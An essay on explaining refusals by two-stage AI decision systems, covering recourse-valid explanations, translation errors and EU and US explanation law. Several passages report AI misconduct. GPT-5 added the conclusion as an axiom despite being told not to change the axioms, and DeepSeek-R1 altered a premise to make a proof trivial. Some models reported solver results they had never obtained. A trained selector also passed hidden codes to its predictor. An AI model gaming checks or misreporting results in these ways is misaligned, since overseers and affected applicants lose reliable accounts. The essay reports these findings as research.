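US public housing rules exclude families with net assets above $100,000 and, separately, families that own a home suitable to live in. In a test case where both rules applied, the language model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. What the model said about the assets was true, but if the family got its assets below $100,000 and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

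*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses this case to introduce a property called recourse validity. An explanation is recourse-valid if changing only the facts it names could lead to approval of the same request. A student who wants a Pell grant, a form of US federal student aid, does not have recourse if she would have to ask for a different kind of aid.

In this analysis, a reason is a minimal group of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. There are two reasons for refusing the family, each a single fact. In other cases, a reason combines several facts. For example, food aid rules exclude someone who studies at least half-time and meets no student exemption, and neither fact alone is enough.

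Each reason is a set of facts that together guarantee refusal, so the applicant has to change at least one fact in every reason to get approved. If the letter names no facts from one of her reasons, changing only the named facts leaves that reason intact, and she will still be refused. But if it names at least one fact from every reason, the remaining facts don't guarantee refusal, and some change to the named facts will get her approved. A letter that gives only one reason therefore helps only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason.

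To put this formally, let x be the applicant's facts, D the decision rule, and C the facts the letter names, leaving out any that define the request. The letter is recourse-valid if there is a set of facts y such that

D(y) = approve, and y matches x on every fact outside C

Let R₁, …, Rₖ be all the reasons for refusal, again without the facts that define the request. If the request alone does not guarantee refusal, the condition is equivalent to

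C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k

which means that C has at least one fact in common with each reason. For the family, R₁ = {assets} and R₂ = {home}. A letter with C = {assets} fails because it has nothing in common with R₂, while C = {assets, home} passes.

In an invented example, a hardship fund refuses students who have no job and students who live with their parents. An applicant who falls under both rules has two reasons for refusal, {student, no job} and {student, lives with parents}. A letter that gives only the first reason in full is recourse-valid, because leaving her course would remove both reasons. But if she responds by finding a job, the fund will still refuse her. Recourse validity is therefore a generous test, because it requires only that some change to the named facts would work, even if the letter doesn't identify that change.

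Arunkumar V applied the test to seven rule systems. Three covered US food aid, public housing and federal student aid, and four controlled access to documents or software. In six of them, 95% to 100% of the refusals with two or more reasons had no single correct reason that gave recourse. The exception was a set of permissions for the code-sharing site GitHub. All the reasons there shared a fact about the user's role, so any one of them gave recourse.

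Several reasons applied in 70% of food aid refusals, 95% of student aid refusals and 96% of public housing refusals. These figures count every possible combination of facts once, however unlikely, so they describe the rules, not the people who apply. If citizenship, age and similar facts are held fixed, between 45% and 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons would stand whatever else changed. An honest letter would include that information, but the study did not measure whether language models include it.

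### Which models and prompts did better

Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals by these systems. In the standard test, each model received the rules, the facts and the decision, and explained the refusal in two to four sentences for an audit log. On refusals with several reasons, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave recourse-valid explanations 99% of the time, and Gemma-3-12B 23%. The table shows the average share of recourse-valid explanations by number of reasons. Open models are ones anyone can download, and the small ones here have 8 to 21 billion parameters.

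| | Two reasons | Three reasons | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 59% | 33% | 12% |
| Small open models, asked to name every rule | 90% | 71% | 43% |
| Four open models that reasoned before answering | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Leading commercial models | 99% | 98% | 84% |

Asking for every rule raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking a model to tell the applicant exactly what would have to change made almost no difference in the three small models Arunkumar V tested this way. Their specific advice was even less reliable, and applicants who followed it exactly would have succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time. Most small models did somewhat better when they wrote for the applicant instead of for an audit log, mainly because they could write more.

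Checking whether the stated reasons are true doesn't catch these failures. Three language models judged the explanations and gave 84% to 89% of them one of the top two marks for correctness. With GPT-6 Luna, the best of the three judges, an explanation that gave recourse had a 62% chance of getting a higher correctness mark than one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. When Luna instead judged whether acting on the explanation would work, that chance rose to 97%. The housing letter would presumably also pass the consistency check that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built for food aid notices, because that check doesn't look for other reasons.

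A two-stage system has an advantage here because its executor can compute the full set of reasons exactly. The study's version of the public housing rules had 2,304 possible combinations of facts, and a program can check them all to find every minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal. A program with many more facts would need a more efficient search. The operator has to request this analysis, though, because many programs stop at the first rule an applicant fails. The trace then contains only one reason, and although it is faithful by construction, it is no more useful to the family than Gemma's letter.

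When three small models received the complete list of computed reasons, 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid, compared with 23% to 40% in the standard test. A template could print the list directly, but the letter would sometimes be long, because refusals with four or more reasons required changes to 4.5 facts on average. A US lender that keeps to the usual limit of four reasons could leave out a fifth that would be enough for another refusal. Arunkumar V suggests that a benefit notice should either name every reason or tell the applicant that more than one applies, which takes only a sentence.

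### Changing a fact in real life

A complete list shows the applicant which entries in the record have to change, but she can change them only through her actions, and one action may change several entries at once.

Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of annual income and four points for each year in the current job, and requires 60 points. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 40 + 12 = 52. The executor correctly calculates that another $8,000 of income would be enough. She finds a job that pays $48,000, which resets her years in the job to zero, and her score falls to 48. If she had stayed another year and received a $4,000 raise, she would have scored 44 + 16 = 60.

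This example adapts one by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They argue that both kinds of explanation select a few facts and withhold the rest, so they help people only if several assumptions hold. One is that a change in a recorded fact corresponds to a clear action in the world. Another is that a lender can compare different changes using only its own data. One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, but neither lender could tell from its figure which change would be easier for this applicant.

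A lender may also explain its decision without considering the rest of the applicant's life. If it tells a man that he hasn't been in his job long enough, he may still want to leave for one with better health insurance. The lender could give better advice if it knew about his health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that collecting this information to respect his choices would invade his privacy.

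They also question the assumptions that the model stays the same, that increasing a favorable attribute always helps, and that the only possible results are approval and refusal. A model might score people with two to four years in a job above those with five or more, so someone advised to stay longer in a job could stay too long. And an applicant who learns how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate may learn nothing about how to get a lower one. A transparent executor makes these problems easier to handle. Anyone can see whether more years always earn more points, and the lender can calculate what an applicant would need for each interest rate. The lender can also keep the old rules in force for people who have acted on its advice. Wachter and two colleagues similarly proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise.

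Principal reasons and counterfactuals also serve different purposes. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most against an applicant, including those she can't change. Counterfactuals tend to focus on whatever is easiest to change, so they can hide that a refusal depended mostly on something like her age. An applicant needs the principal reasons if she suspects discrimination, but may prefer the counterfactual if she only wants the loan.

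An executor can compute both, but the lender still chooses what to put in the letter. For example, it could tell the applicant how to qualify at the interest rate that earns the lender the most. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders at least disclose how they generate their explanations, and that lawmakers consider requiring them to act in the applicant's best interests when explaining a decision. Another remedy is a tool that lets applicants try out different changes. Lenders that want to keep their models secret will resist this, since enough trials could reveal the model. A lender that publishes its points table doesn't have that reason to resist.

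## How does the translator go wrong?

Some of a translator's mistakes are noticed because they stop the executor from running, but others go unnoticed. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a January 2024 language model translated English rules into code. In a warm-up example, the model called a function that did not exist, which was easy to catch because the code would not run. It then translated four more rules, and three of the results ran and looked plausible but were wrong. One rule concerned a satellite and the International Space Station, but the code measured distance with a function that ignores altitude, so it returns 0 meters between a point 400 kilometers up and the ground directly below it.

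Newer models translate better but still make silent mistakes of this kind. If the documents allow several readings of a fact, the translator's choice of reading can also settle the outcome before the executor runs, and that choice is harder to call a mistake.

### Translating logic problems

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) investigated whether language models distort a translation to make a proof succeed, in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from 2025. Each problem had premises in English and a conclusion, and the model had to decide whether the premises proved the conclusion, disproved it or left it open. To do so, it translated the premises into axioms in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms match the English.

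In one setup, the model wrote the axioms and the proof in a single pass. When it could choose its answer, 94% to 98% of its definite answers were right. Kim and colleagues then told it which answer to prove, ran every problem in both directions, and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. A model could have proved both a statement and its opposite by distorting its translation, but this was rare. The models usually reported failure instead.

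Another language model judged 124 of the wrong answers from these single-pass runs and considered the translation faithful in 95 of them. The hint seemed to have some effect, since 35% of the wrong answers with it rested on an unfaithful translation, compared with 16% without it, though these were only 17 and 12 cases. Kim and colleagues concluded that there was no sign of systematic gaming in a single pass, but added that their checks may have missed some distortions.

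In the other setup, the model first wrote only the axioms. In a separate step, it received those axioms and the original problem, and had to write a proof without changing the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs, apparently after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. The judge examined 105 of these cases, and in 59 of them the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the axioms from the two steps reveals such additions.

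DeepSeek-R1 made its mistakes in the translation and almost never changed its axioms afterward, so the axioms from the two steps matched. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it were already about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the observation that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its answer was correct, and the judge missed the altered premise.

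On the same problem, GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate. It couldn't find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain".

Kim and colleagues give no rate for undetected mistranslations. They checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that it had missed an error in six. On the larger of the two problem sets, 22% of DeepSeek-R1's definite answers were wrong in the two-step setup, compared with 6% in a single pass.

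Only DeepSeek-R1's kind of error carries over directly to two-stage systems. GPT-5 could add axioms because a language model wrote both the translation and the proof. In a two-stage system, a fixed program receives only the formal record and cannot add facts to it, but it would process DeepSeek-R1's altered premise without flagging an error.

The two-step setup also gave less consistent answers. On the larger problem set, GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 94% of problems in a single pass, but for only 72% in two steps. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92% to 68%. This was partly because the translation varied between runs. A premise beginning "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. An applicant who submitted the same file twice might therefore get two different records, and each decision,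 whether refusal or approval, would come with a faithful explanation.

### Error rates on tax forms

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are both more than a year old, and newer models do much better on some legal texts. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that as models improve, they could turn entire legal systems into programs. The best results so far come from tax forms. The table shows how well each model tested by Han and colleagues translated forms for the 2025 tax year in a single attempt, before any repairs.

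| Model | Returns with every cell correct | Cells correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 99.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 90.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 17.5% | 73.3% |

Judging by these percentages, the sample was about 40 returns, although the paper describes 51. With 40 returns, each one changes a score by 2.5 points. The gap between GPT-6 and the others is far too large to be explained by a difference of one return.

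A model can translate most cells correctly and still get most tax returns wrong, because each cell may depend on a long chain of earlier ones. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 got about 91% of cells right but only 35% of returns, even after repairs. The main cause was that it mistranslated the line of the main tax form that calculates the refund, which made every return with a refund wrong.

Accuracy also varied with the year of the forms. Claude Opus 5.5 got 92% of returns right in a single attempt on the 2024 forms, but only 52.5% on the 2025 forms. The cause isn't clear, but an agency that tests a translator on one year's rules should not assume it will handle the next year's equally well.

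A translation can get a perfect test score and still contain errors, because the test returns for 2025 exercised only about 73% of the alternative paths through the program. Han and colleagues therefore used formal proofs to compare Claude Opus 5.5's versions of 50 sampled cells with human-written ones. The two versions were equivalent in 43 cells. The model was wrong in six, and the human version was wrong in one, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

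### Error rates on contracts

Contracts leave much more unsaid than tax forms, which tell ordinary people what to calculate one line at a time. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each model translated a clause and a claim about it into logic, and a solver then checked whether the clause proved the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

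The results were wrong in 25.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The other three models fell between them. For Llama, 28.7% of translations produced no usable program even after three attempts at repair, and these failures were easy to see. Claude had no such failures, so all its errors were silent. Claude's true error rate may be lower than 25.5%, because the paper's breakdown of its errors by type adds up to only 12%.

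Many of the difficulties concerned unstated assumptions. One clause allowed a company to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the company had received it. The claim was that the company could use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. Most readers would probably agree, but the claim follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, so the translator has to decide whether to add that assumption. Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes invented rules with no basis in the text. For example, a model translating a clause about returning materials on request added rules about permissions and about obligations that outlast the contract.

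People had trouble with these questions too. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of the cases, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim needed an extra assumption. Some of the measured errors may therefore be cases where competent readers would disagree. This doesn't help an applicant much, because the formal record will contain one reading and usually won't show that there was another.

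Wang and colleagues also asked the models to run the solver themselves and report its answer. All five sometimes reported a result the solver had not produced, apparently without running it. This happened in 15.3% of cases with the best model and 52.5% with the worst. An operator that lets the language model report the executor's result could therefore lose the guarantee of faithfulness altogether, although its notices would look the same.

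Neither study covered benefit rules. An income limit is as concrete as a line on a tax form, but a term such as "good cause" is probably vaguer than most contract clauses, so a single error rate for all benefit rules would not be very informative.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson and colleagues found that language models have particular trouble when one exception overrides another. The researchers all work for Aethis and compare its system with these models, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published their test cases and code, so others can check the result.

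Most of Simpson and colleagues' tests measured how well models apply rules directly, not how well they translate them. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft questions correctly. They then asked it each of the seven failed questions ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. Each time, it rejected someone who qualified, usually because it overlooked an exemption that applied regardless of age. Asking it to consider each exemption separately reduced these wrongful rejections to four, but it then wrongly approved 20 people. By April, the model was answering 67 of the 68 questions correctly with the original instructions.

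Simpson and colleagues responded by writing 20 harder questions about construction insurance. GPT-5.4 answered all of them correctly when set to reason briefly first. At its default setting, it missed a question about a gap between two exceptions, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

A model that misreads an exception when applying a rule might misread it the same way when translating the rule. Simpson and colleagues did not measure how often that happens, but they call rule authoring the bottleneck. They also acknowledge that the experts' test cases can catch errors only in situations the experts thought to include.

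Their most useful evidence about translators comes from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks. In nine of them, a language model extracted facts from each text and the company's program applied a rule to those facts. The combination got 49 of 949 cases wrong, or 5.2%. On the same cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 78 wrong and Claude Opus 4.7 alone got 70 wrong. The combination's error rate ranged from 0 in 27 cases about loan agreements to 7 in 55 about whether a contract required confidential information to be explicitly labeled.

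The advantage over the two Claude models was clearest when a rule had several separate conditions. On the six tasks that Simpson and colleagues picked at random, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Most of these tasks required only a single judgment about a text, so the program could add almost nothing and the result depended on the translator.

A better legal reasoner isn't necessarily a better translator. On questions about whether evidence counts as hearsay, Opus 4.7 did better than Sonnet 4.6 when each answered alone, with 83.0% correct against 76.6%. When they only extracted the facts for the program, Sonnet did better, with 90.4% against 86.2%. The second difference is four cases out of 94, so it may not mean much, but an operator would be wise to test the translator on extracting facts.

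### How a first stage can pass on its own prediction

In all these tests, the translator was supposed to report what a text said, and it sometimes got this wrong. A first stage can also make the prediction itself and hide it in the features it passes on. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed this with images of handwritten digits.

Some methods train two neural networks together. The selector chooses a few pixels from an image of a digit, and the predictor names the digit from those pixels alone. The chosen pixels are supposed to explain the answer because the predictor sees nothing else. When researchers tested one popular method, the selector passed on only one of the 784 pixels, and the predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

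One pixel can't show what a digit looks like. The selector had already identified the digit and used the pixel's position as a code for it. For example, it might choose a pixel near the top left for every 3 and one near the bottom for every 7. The predictor had learned the code during training. Jethani and colleagues then gave the same pixels to a separate network trained on randomly chosen ones, which had not learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, the same method's accuracy fell from 75% to 54%, when guessing would have been right about half the time.

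A selector can also leave out a fact it used to decide which other facts mattered. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart damage. If a patient's troponin level is abnormal, heart scans are the best guide to her risk of dying. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector could use the level to choose between the two and then pass on only the scan or the X-ray, so the explanation would not mention troponin. Similarly, a lender's translator might examine some applicants' bank statements more closely because of their occupation, and then record only what it found there.

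Concept bottleneck models are closer to two-stage systems, because the features they pass on have names. One network looks at a photo of a bird and estimates concepts such as "red beak", and another part of the model predicts the species from those concepts. Researchers have found that the concepts can carry extra information, a problem they call leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the answer as

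I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the correct answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's version of "red beak" leaks if it reveals more about the species than the actual color of the beak would.

This can happen when the model passes on a number instead of yes or no. A hypothetical lending model might rate "unstable income" at 0.71 for people it expects to repay and 0.72 for people it doesn't. A reader would treat the two ratings as the same, but a second stage trained on them could learn to use the difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, so checking their accuracy won't necessarily reveal the problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates leakage with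 only two yes-or-no concepts and an answer that is yes if either concept is. The leaked information appears as extra structure in the concept values.

Leakage depends on the model's design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that one existing model leaked strongly because its second stage took information about the answer from continuous concept values, and that the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in the same tests.

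A fixed executor blocks hidden codes of this kind. If the rule only checks whether income is above €2,000, the executor ignores any pattern in the cents. Hidden codes could again affect decisions if a lender trained a new scoring model on the translator's output, even if that model were a simple points table.

However, a fixed rule does not guarantee that the facts are right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes "reasoning shortcuts", in which a model gets the right answers under a correct rule while misidentifying the facts. Suppose an agency refuses a benefit if either income or savings are too high, and trains its translator to reproduce past decisions. If the translator recorded an applicant's savings as too high when it was actually her income, she would still be refused, so the training would not penalize the mistake and a check of the decisions alone would not find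 it. But her refusal notice would wrongly give high savings as the reason. An operator that uses a general-purpose language model without training it on past decisions avoids this problem.

### Three ambiguous facts

A translator doesn't need a hidden code if it can choose between several plausible readings. In an invented case, a woman applies for a loan, and her documents leave three items on her bank statements open to interpretation. She sends her sister €200 a month, which could be a gift or the repayment of a debt. She had no salary for three months, which could mean a planned break or unemployment. Her bank returned a payment, either because she had disputed the bill or because she had too little money in her account.

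The lender's rule is to refuse anyone with an undisclosed debt, recent unemployment or a missed payment. Each of these three facts has two possible readings, so the translator can write eight different records.

| Transfers to sister | Months without salary | Returned payment | Decision | Reason in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Planned break | Disputed bill | Approve | None |
| Debt | Planned break | Disputed bill | Refuse | Undisclosed debt |
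| Gifts | Unemployment | Disputed bill | Refuse | Recent unemployment |
| Gifts | Planned break | Missed payment | Refuse | Missed payment |
| Debt | Unemployment | Disputed bill | Refuse | Undisclosed debt, recent unemployment |
| Debt | Planned break | Missed payment | Refuse | Undisclosed debt, missed payment |
| Gifts | Unemployment | Missed payment | Refuse | Recent unemployment, missed payment |
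| Debt | Unemployment | Missed payment | Refuse | All three |

Seven of the eight records lead to a refusal, and in each case the notice accurately reports what the executor did. The documents are consistent with all eight records, so it is hard to call any of them a mistranslation. The rule was the same every time, so the translator's choice of readings determined both the outcome and the reasons the woman would receive. If she replied with proof that the transfers were gifts, the lender might run the translator again, and it might then read the three months without salary as unemployment.

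Small differences in how a translator reads ambiguous facts can add up to large differences between groups. If it reads each of the three facts against an applicant with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of refusal = 1 − (1 − p)³

Suppose p is 10% for applicants with familiar surnames and 20% for those with foreign ones. The lender would refuse 27.1% of the first group and 48.8% of the second, although their documents were equally ambiguous and the rule was identical. The second group's approval rate would be 0.70 times the first's, a ratio that New York City requires to be calculated for hiring tools. Nobody could see this disparity from a single notice, since every notice would be faithful.

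The rule's design affects how much the translator's readings matter. If the lender refused only people with all three problems, the refusal rates would be 0.1% and 0.8%. People in the second group would still be eight times as likely to be refused, but far fewer of them would be.

### What experiments have shown

The surname example is a calculation, and none of the studies described here tested whether language models read ambiguous documents less favorably for some groups of people. The evidence for silent mistranslation is strong and includes 2026 models working on real tax forms and contracts. Hidden codes are also well established, but the evidence comes from image models whose two stages were trained together.

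A language model might choose a reading because of what it would let the model prove. The closest evidence of this is DeepSeek-R1's translation of the Olympic medals problem, in which the model recognized that one reading would make the proof trivial and then used it. This is a single example, and the model's reasoning doesn't prove that it chose the reading for that reason. The single-pass runs suggest otherwise, because both models usually admitted failure even when Kim and colleagues had told them which answer to prove.

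The models in that experiment could answer "uncertain" or report that they had found no proof, but a translator in a benefits office may have less opportunity to report failure. If the formal record has one field for income and another for loans, and no way to mark a transfer as unclear, the translator has to choose between them. Its choice could also depend on how much information it has about the rule. A translator given only the documents and a list of fields has less information about which entry would lead to a refusal, though a field called "undisclosed debt" is a strong hint.

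The operator can produce the same effect even when the model follows its instructions perfectly. A lender might instruct the translator to treat every unexplained transfer as a debt. The woman who sends money to her sister would then be refused under a policy that appears nowhere in the executor's rules.

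## Would a two-stage system meet the legal standards?

Suppose the woman whose brother lent her €500 applies for a benefit, a loan and a job, and a different two-stage system handles each application. Each time, the translator misreads one thing and the executor makes no errors.

| | Benefit | Loan | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her documents | Wages of €1,600 and a €500 loan from her brother | Wages of €1,600, debt repayments of €480 and a €200 gift to her sister | Six years of work, a two-year break, then four more years of work |
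| Formal record | Income of €2,100 | Repayments of €680 | Four years of experience |
| Rule | Income of €2,000 or less | Repayments of 40% of wages or less | Five years of experience or more |
| Result | Refuse | Refuse, at 42.5% | Reject |
| Correct result | Grant | Approve, at 30% | Interview |

She receives three notices:

> Your monthly income is €2,100. The limit for this benefit is €2,000, so we have refused your application.

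> Your debt repayments take up 42.5% of your income. Our limit is 40%, so we have refused your loan.

> This job requires five years of experience. You have four, so we will not invite you to an interview.

All three are faithful to the calculation but wrong about the woman. Exact counterfactuals would not help her, because the lender could tell her to cut her repayments by €40 a month or earn €100 more when she could already take on another €160 of repayments and still qualify.

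Each operator could instead send an itemized notice that lists the entries and the source document for each. The benefit office would write that it had counted a €500 transfer on page 2 of her bank statement as income, and she would see the mistake at once. Her right to insist on this longer notice depends on the law she uses.

No court appears to have ruled on how to explain a decision when a language model extracts the facts for a fixed program. The answers are therefore inferences from rulings about other systems and from draft EU guidelines on a closely related question.

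### Is the factor the figure or the text behind it?

Regulation B applies only to the loan. A US lender with the same figures in dollars would probably use the sample reason "Excessive obligations in relation to income". That reason is accurate if the factor the lender considered was the recorded ratio, but incomplete if the factor was the transfer to her sister, or whatever in the bank statement led the model to record a repayment.

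The official commentary requires reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and the executor scored only the ratio. A loan officer who misread the same statement would give the same reason, and few people would call it inaccurate, because she refused on the basis of the ratio she had calculated. Congress also hoped that notices would expose lenders' mistakes, which makes sense only if a lender can be wrong about the facts and still state its reasons correctly.

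On the other hand, "considered" should cover something that "scored" does not, and the language model considered much more than a ratio. It may have taken into account the payee, the amount and how regularly she sent it. Where a scoring system and a loan officer both contribute to a refusal, the commentary can require reasons from both stages. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), its withdrawn circular on complex algorithms, also applied the duty to lenders that used AI "in any aspect of their credit decisions", which would include reading bank statements.

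For an ordinary misreading, the ratio is probably the factor to disclose. The answer should change if the model recorded a repayment because of the sister's foreign surname, since the surname would have helped cause the refusal and a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

By the definition that Shanklin and colleagues use, the loan notice is completely faithful if the model is the executor g and the input is the formal record z. But the lender's whole system computes

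decision = g(T(x))

where T is the translator and x is the bank statement. If changing only the surname in x changes the decision, then a notice that gives only the ratio is not a complete account of that system. An examiner could test this by running the translator again with a different surname. A court that cared about the law's purpose of preventing discrimination would have good reason to look at the whole system, but none has yet had to choose.

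The reason must also be specific. The loan notice passes because its phrase comes from the official sample form, which protects lenders that use it properly. An even vaguer notice without the figures would also pass. Yet the woman, like Fischl, would struggle to find the mistake, since she knows that she repays €480 and would assume that the lender meant those debts.

### Does the "procedure actually applied" include the translation?

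If nobody reviews the three refusals, Article 22 of the GDPR applies and the woman can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union described this as an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The short notices nearly meet this standard if the procedure starts with the formal record, but they leave out the step that went wrong if it starts with her documents.

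The wording of the judgment favors an explanation that starts with the documents. The Court referred to the automated use of personal data "with a view to obtaining a specific result", and a translator uses her bank statement to obtain one. She must also be able to understand which of her data the operator used. That includes the whole statement, because the translator used all of it, even though the executor used only a few numbers. The Court also read "logic" broadly, noting that the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR use words that mean "procedure" and "principles".

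An operator could reply that the Court did not want every step described, and that it treated the right to check one's data separately. On that view, the translator only prepares the data, so a misread transfer is inaccurate data and has nothing to do with the logic.

This reply is convincing when software copies €1,600 from a payslip, because no principle is involved. It is much weaker when software classifies a transfer from a brother as income. That classification depends on some idea of what counts as income, and it decides the case. If the agency had written that idea into the executor as a rule, it would have to explain the rule, and it should have the same duty when it leaves the classification to a language model.

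So the explanation should cover the translation at least where the translator classifies facts. How much the explanation must contain is less clear. A modest one would tell the woman that a language model had classified the transfer, what instructions it had, which line of the statement it relied on and what it recorded. This would help her express her point of view and contest the decision, which is the main purpose the Court gave for the right.

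A stricter court could also require a company to state the principle that the model actually applied. Nobody can reliably state that principle, and the Court refused to accept complexity as an excuse. The company could not then use a language model to classify disputed facts in a fully automated decision, even if its executor were clear.

Counterfactuals, which the Court thought might be enough for CK, could be a compromise between these positions. The benefit office can add the word "loan" to the payment reference and run the translator 20 times. If the model records a loan in 19 of those runs, the office can tell her so. The office would then be describing the model's behavior without claiming to describe its reasoning.

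The operator must also keep the original record. If it runs the translator again when she asks for an explanation, the model may read the transfer correctly this time, and the operator would then explain a result it never used, as the bureau may have done in CK's case.

All three short notices would probably fail as complete answers to a request under Article 15(1)(h). Itemized notices that also described the language model's role would probably pass, unless the courts require an explanation of the model's own principles.

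### Where is the decision?

An operator can avoid Article 22 by having a person genuinely make the decision. Suppose a clerk considers the formal record and the executor's proposal, then refuses the benefit. To rely on Article 22, the woman would have to show that the clerk's role was only symbolic, or that an earlier step was itself an automated decision.

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examined profiling that happens in several stages, some automated and some manual. They identified five complications, one of which is that the GDPR does not make clear where in such a process the decision occurs. The other four also arise with translators.

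- Human involvement may not reach everyone. If a clerk sees only the files in which the translator has marked an entry as uncertain, the office can truthfully claim that people take part in its decisions. But nobody will look at the woman's file if the model was confident that the €500 was income.
- It is unclear whether a step counts as significant because of its possible effects or its actual ones. The same misreading would do no harm to someone who earned €1,000, because her recorded income would still be under the limit.
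- An automated step can rule out an outcome before a person gets involved. A clerk who sees only "other income €500" has no reason to think about the exception for loans.
- Attention to the final step can distract from earlier ones. A court might examine the clerk's work carefully and never ask who classified the transfer.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic systems. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, thought perhaps the most significant problem was the law's focus on the final decision, because earlier automated steps shape the choices left to the person who makes it.

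The SCHUFA judgment later settled part of this question by treating a credit score as a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this brings many AI scoring services under Article 22, even if someone elsewhere nominally makes the decision. A translator's output might seem an even clearer case, because the executor relies on it completely.

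Shortly before that judgment, Davis and Schwemer (2023) argued in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that "decision" should be read broadly, to include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for someone. They relied partly on recital 71, which states that a decision "may include a measure", and partly on the purpose of the article, since companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by adding a person whose involvement made no practical difference.

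Davis and Schwemer also raise the obvious objection that the word "solely" in Article 22 would exclude very little if automated steps counted as decisions in their own right. They cite a narrower definition by the legal scholar Bygrave, under which deciding about someone ordinarily means adopting "a particular attitude, opinion or stance" toward that person. Steps that only prepare or support a decision are not decisions in this sense. With its score, SCHUFA took a view on whether a woman would pay her debts, while "other income €500" only describes one transfer.

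The definition of profiling supports a similar distinction. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as her economic situation or performance at work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that an evaluation always involves some prediction, assessment or judgment. Copying a wage from a payslip therefore isn't profiling. Classifying a transfer as income probably is profiling if the system does so to assess someone's finances, and recording that a candidate has "limited experience" almost certainly is. But Article 22 covers profiling only if the profiling leads to a decision or is itself a decision.

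Earlier disputes about preliminary steps have left the question open. SyRI was a Dutch government system that flagged people as possible welfare fraudsters. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report about someone significantly affected that person, but declined to decide whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR. In the United Kingdom, the Home Office said the software it used to sort visa applications was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the software in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, according to *When is a decision automated?*

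A court would probably not treat a single factual entry as a decision. It would be more likely to do so if a separate company calculated a figure from applicants' bank statements, such as a repayment burden of 42.5%, and sold it to lenders. If a lender refused almost everyone above 40%, the company would be in nearly the same position as SCHUFA. However, recent German and Austrian rulings demand proof of a score's influence, which makes it less certain that a court would treat the figure as a decision.

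When one organization runs both stages and nobody reviews the result, the refusal is an automated decision, regardless of where the translator's part begins or ends.

### When must the operator mention the language model?

The Consumer Credit Directive applies to the loan even if the lender automated only part of the assessment, so the woman doesn't have to show where in the system the decision was made. If she asks, the lender must explain the logic and the risks of the automated processing. Misreading is an obvious risk when a language model reads bank statements, so a lender that replied by repeating the short notice would probably break the rule. The lender would probably comply if it gave her an itemized explanation and warned her about misreadings.

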